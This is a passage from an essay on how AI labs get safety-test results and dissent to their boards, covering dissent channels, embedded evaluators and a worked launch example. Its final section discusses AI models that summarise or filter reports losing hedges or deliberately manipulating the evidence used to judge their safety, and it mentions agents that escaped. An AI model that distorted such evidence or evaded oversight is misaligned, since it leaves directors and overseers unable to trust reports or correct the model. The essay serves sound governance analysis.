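Directors need summaries, but a summary is safer if the original figures are on the same page. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers prepared a slide on whether the foam could have seriously damaged the shuttle. The title was reassuring, but a line near the bottom gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests behind that reassurance. The investigators criticised the slide because a busy manager could easily miss that the foam was 640 times bigger than anything in the tests.

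The summary in the board's papers should therefore give the few facts that could change the decision. For the invented lab, these are the failure rate, the limit, the number of trials and whether anyone has tested the model with its current protections. A spreadsheet of the full results would not be enough on its own, but the lab can attach one for directors who want to check.

The summary should also record who disagreed. At Thiokol, the managers' signed recommendation to launch Challenger did not mention that their engineers still objected. If the recommendation had included a form asking the engineers for their own view, the objection would have reached NASA's senior officials. Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can formally file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel must review. At Anthropic, the board sees staff comments on a risk report only after executives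 have decided.

If a lab records dissent, some people will not sign an objection their boss can read, and others may object to everything so that nobody can blame them later. Naming one person to argue against each release would make dissent part of that person's job, though colleagues may learn to discount an objection they know is compulsory.

### Anonymous warnings and outside evaluators

An anonymous channel suits staff who are unwilling to sign a warning. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports made this way and hears promptly about any the company has confirmed that involve a material safety risk.

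This channel is well designed because no single executive can block it. But it covers only breaches of the company's policy, and a model can be dangerous without breaching the policy. The invented lab might also still be investigating its team lead's report when the model came out. The channel California requires covers a wider range of dangers but has a similar delay.

In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch reported that US companies whose staff made more use of internal hotlines faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Hotline use may not have caused this, but the finding is a reason not to treat a fall in reports as good news, as Boeing's directors might have done a month before the door plug accident.

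Outside evaluators can report risks more freely than employees, because their careers don't depend on the lab's managers. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would let outsiders work inside it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit that had also studied OpenAI's escaped agents, was starting to get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Amodei (2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

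These evaluators can talk to staff and follow decisions as the company makes them, so they might see a spreadsheet that the vice president had left out of her report. It is less clear whether they would tell the directors. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, so Accenture may hesitate to embarrass Anthropic.

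In the 2025 assessment, all twelve developers scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators wrote. Anthropic has since promised that the outside reviewers of its risk reports can publish their concerns freely, apart from confidential information. However, the reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, by which time the company may already have released the model. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing these reviews before the board's review.

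For a warning to reach the board before the launch, an evaluator would need the right to contact the committee's chair directly, without showing the message to managers first.

### The launch under this structure

Suppose the invented lab has a fixed trigger, an audit team and a direct line to its safety committee. The test software records 12 failures in 40 trials. Within an hour, it sends the committee's chair a page showing the 30% failure rate, the 20% limit and the range of plausible true rates. The page also has a box for whether anyone has tested the model with its new filter, and the box is marked "no". The lab can't release the model until the committee has recorded a decision.

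The vice president can still add her view. In the honest-loss case, she writes that nine of the failures came from one style of prompt and that a filter now blocks it. She believes somebody has tested the filter, but she and the chair can both see from the box that nobody has. The chair asks for the test, which takes a few days. If the filtered model passes, the lab releases it slightly late.

In the concealment case, the vice president leaves the figures off her slide, but the chair already has them. To hide them, she would have to falsify the test software's records or persuade the testers not to run the test, and either would involve more people and leave more evidence than writing a reassuring sentence. If she stopped the test, the missing result would trigger an alert.

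In the avoidance case, the chief executive's instruction to keep raw test numbers out of writing does not affect the software, because only the committee can change its settings. If he asks the committee to switch the alerts off, the minutes will show that he asked, and the directors will have to choose whether to keep the board uninformed.

The no-channel case would not arise, unless the directors set all of this up and then never opened the messages.

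The structure also leaves a record of when the result arrived, who opened it, what the vice president added, who objected and what the committee decided. A judge could use it to tell the four cases apart. Delaware's 2025 limits on shareholders' access to company records would matter less, because the figures would be among the papers that directors received.

### Reasons a lab might refuse

Directors might receive more than they can read. Schuett warns that boards can suffer from "assurance fatigue" when several teams send separate reports about the same risks, and recommends combining them. The trigger could alert only the committee's chair at first, and the full board could hear only about results still unresolved a week before launch. But this would make the chair a single point of failure, so at least one other director should also receive the alerts.

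The lab's lawyers would probably object, with some justification, that plaintiffs could use every alert as evidence. A director who read that the model had failed 30% of the time and voted to release it anyway would be much easier to sue than one who saw a green mark. But the spreadsheet already exists, and a court would treat the lab as knowing what its test team knew. Keeping the figures from the directors therefore protects them but does little for the company. Directors who respond to a warning can also benefit from the record, as Boeing's did in 2026.

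The confidentiality of legal advice need not keep a test result from a lab's directors, because under Upjohn v. United States (1981) it does not cover the result itself. The lab can send the directors the result and keep its lawyers' analysis in a separate document. Because the directors act for the client, they can normally read that analysis too without ending its confidentiality. Sharing it with outside evaluators can end that protection. Anthropic lets reviewers see almost everything but reserves the right to remove material when sharing it could have this effect, and it expects such cases to be uncommon.

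Detailed test results can also be dangerous in themselves. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a biological weapon should not be in the email accounts of ten directors, who need the failure rate rather than the instructions. For auditors who do need the transcripts, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, different levels of access and limits on how long someone can use a system. Using the lab's own staff for the most sensitive work reduces the risk of leaks but makes the auditors less independent.

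The hardest objection to answer is that managers may control the auditors. Even if the head of audit formally reports to the board, the chief executive may influence her budget, pay and next job. The committee can reduce that influence by setting her budget and pay, approving any dismissal and meeting her regularly without executives present. Schuett recommends using outside auditors as well, because management often finds informal ways to influence internal auditors. He also notes that few people know both AI and auditing, so a lab might appoint someone who follows every procedure but doesn't notice that a test is meaningless.

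All this would slow launches, perhaps by weeks when auditors found a serious flaw in a test. The delay may give a lab racing its competitors a stronger reason to refuse than any of the others.

### When AI writes or filters the reports

Labs increasingly use AI models for work that people in the reporting chain used to do. A model might run the test, mark the answers, write the summary and decide which alerts a person sees. Anthropic plans to collect records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff and its models. This could catch warnings that people would miss, since no audit team could read everything a large lab produces. A model could also compare each summary with the original result and flag changes, such as "30%" being replaced by "elevated in some settings".

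But models lose information too, especially the hedges that show a result is in doubt. Copies of the same model are also likely to make similar mistakes. If a model wrongly treats a kind of failure as harmless when it writes the summary, it may do the same when it screens the alerts. A second route that runs through the same model would then add little, just as the direct line added nothing when the vice president was hiding the result.

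A model might also distort the evidence deliberately. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used widely inside labs could get the opportunity to manipulate the evidence people use to judge their safety, and it recommends very high standards of proof once AI does much of the analysis. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may find real gaps, and publishing it lets outsiders judge its quality. But it is not an independent check, because any fault in how Anthropic trains its models could affect both the reviewer and the models under assessment.

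A lab can reduce these risks by keeping AI out of at least one reporting route. Simple software can copy the number of failures, the number of trials and the limit into the alert without a model interpreting them. A person can pick some results at random each month and trace them from the test to the board's papers. For checks that only AI can do at the necessary scale, the lab could use another developer's model, though models trained in similar ways may share some weaknesses.

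The audit team could also plant invented failures in the system and count how many reach the committee. The chair and the head of audit would know which ones were false, so that nobody delayed a launch over them. NVIDIA already promises regular safety drills in its framework, though those are for emergencies. Planted failures would let a lab measure the reliability that the four-person calculation had to assume. It would take many of them to get a precise estimate, because even if a lab planted ten and all ten arrived, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

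AI reporting also creates a gap in the law on what a company knows. The *Restatement of Agency* treats a computer program as a tool, not an agent. If a model found the 12 failures and filtered them out before any employee saw them, the lab could argue that it didn't know about them because no employee did. A court might reject that argument, especially if the lab had set the filter to keep bad news from people. A lab could avoid the question by making a named officer responsible for each AI-written report. The officer would sign to confirm that she had checked its main figures against the original results, so the directors would be relying on a person they could question.
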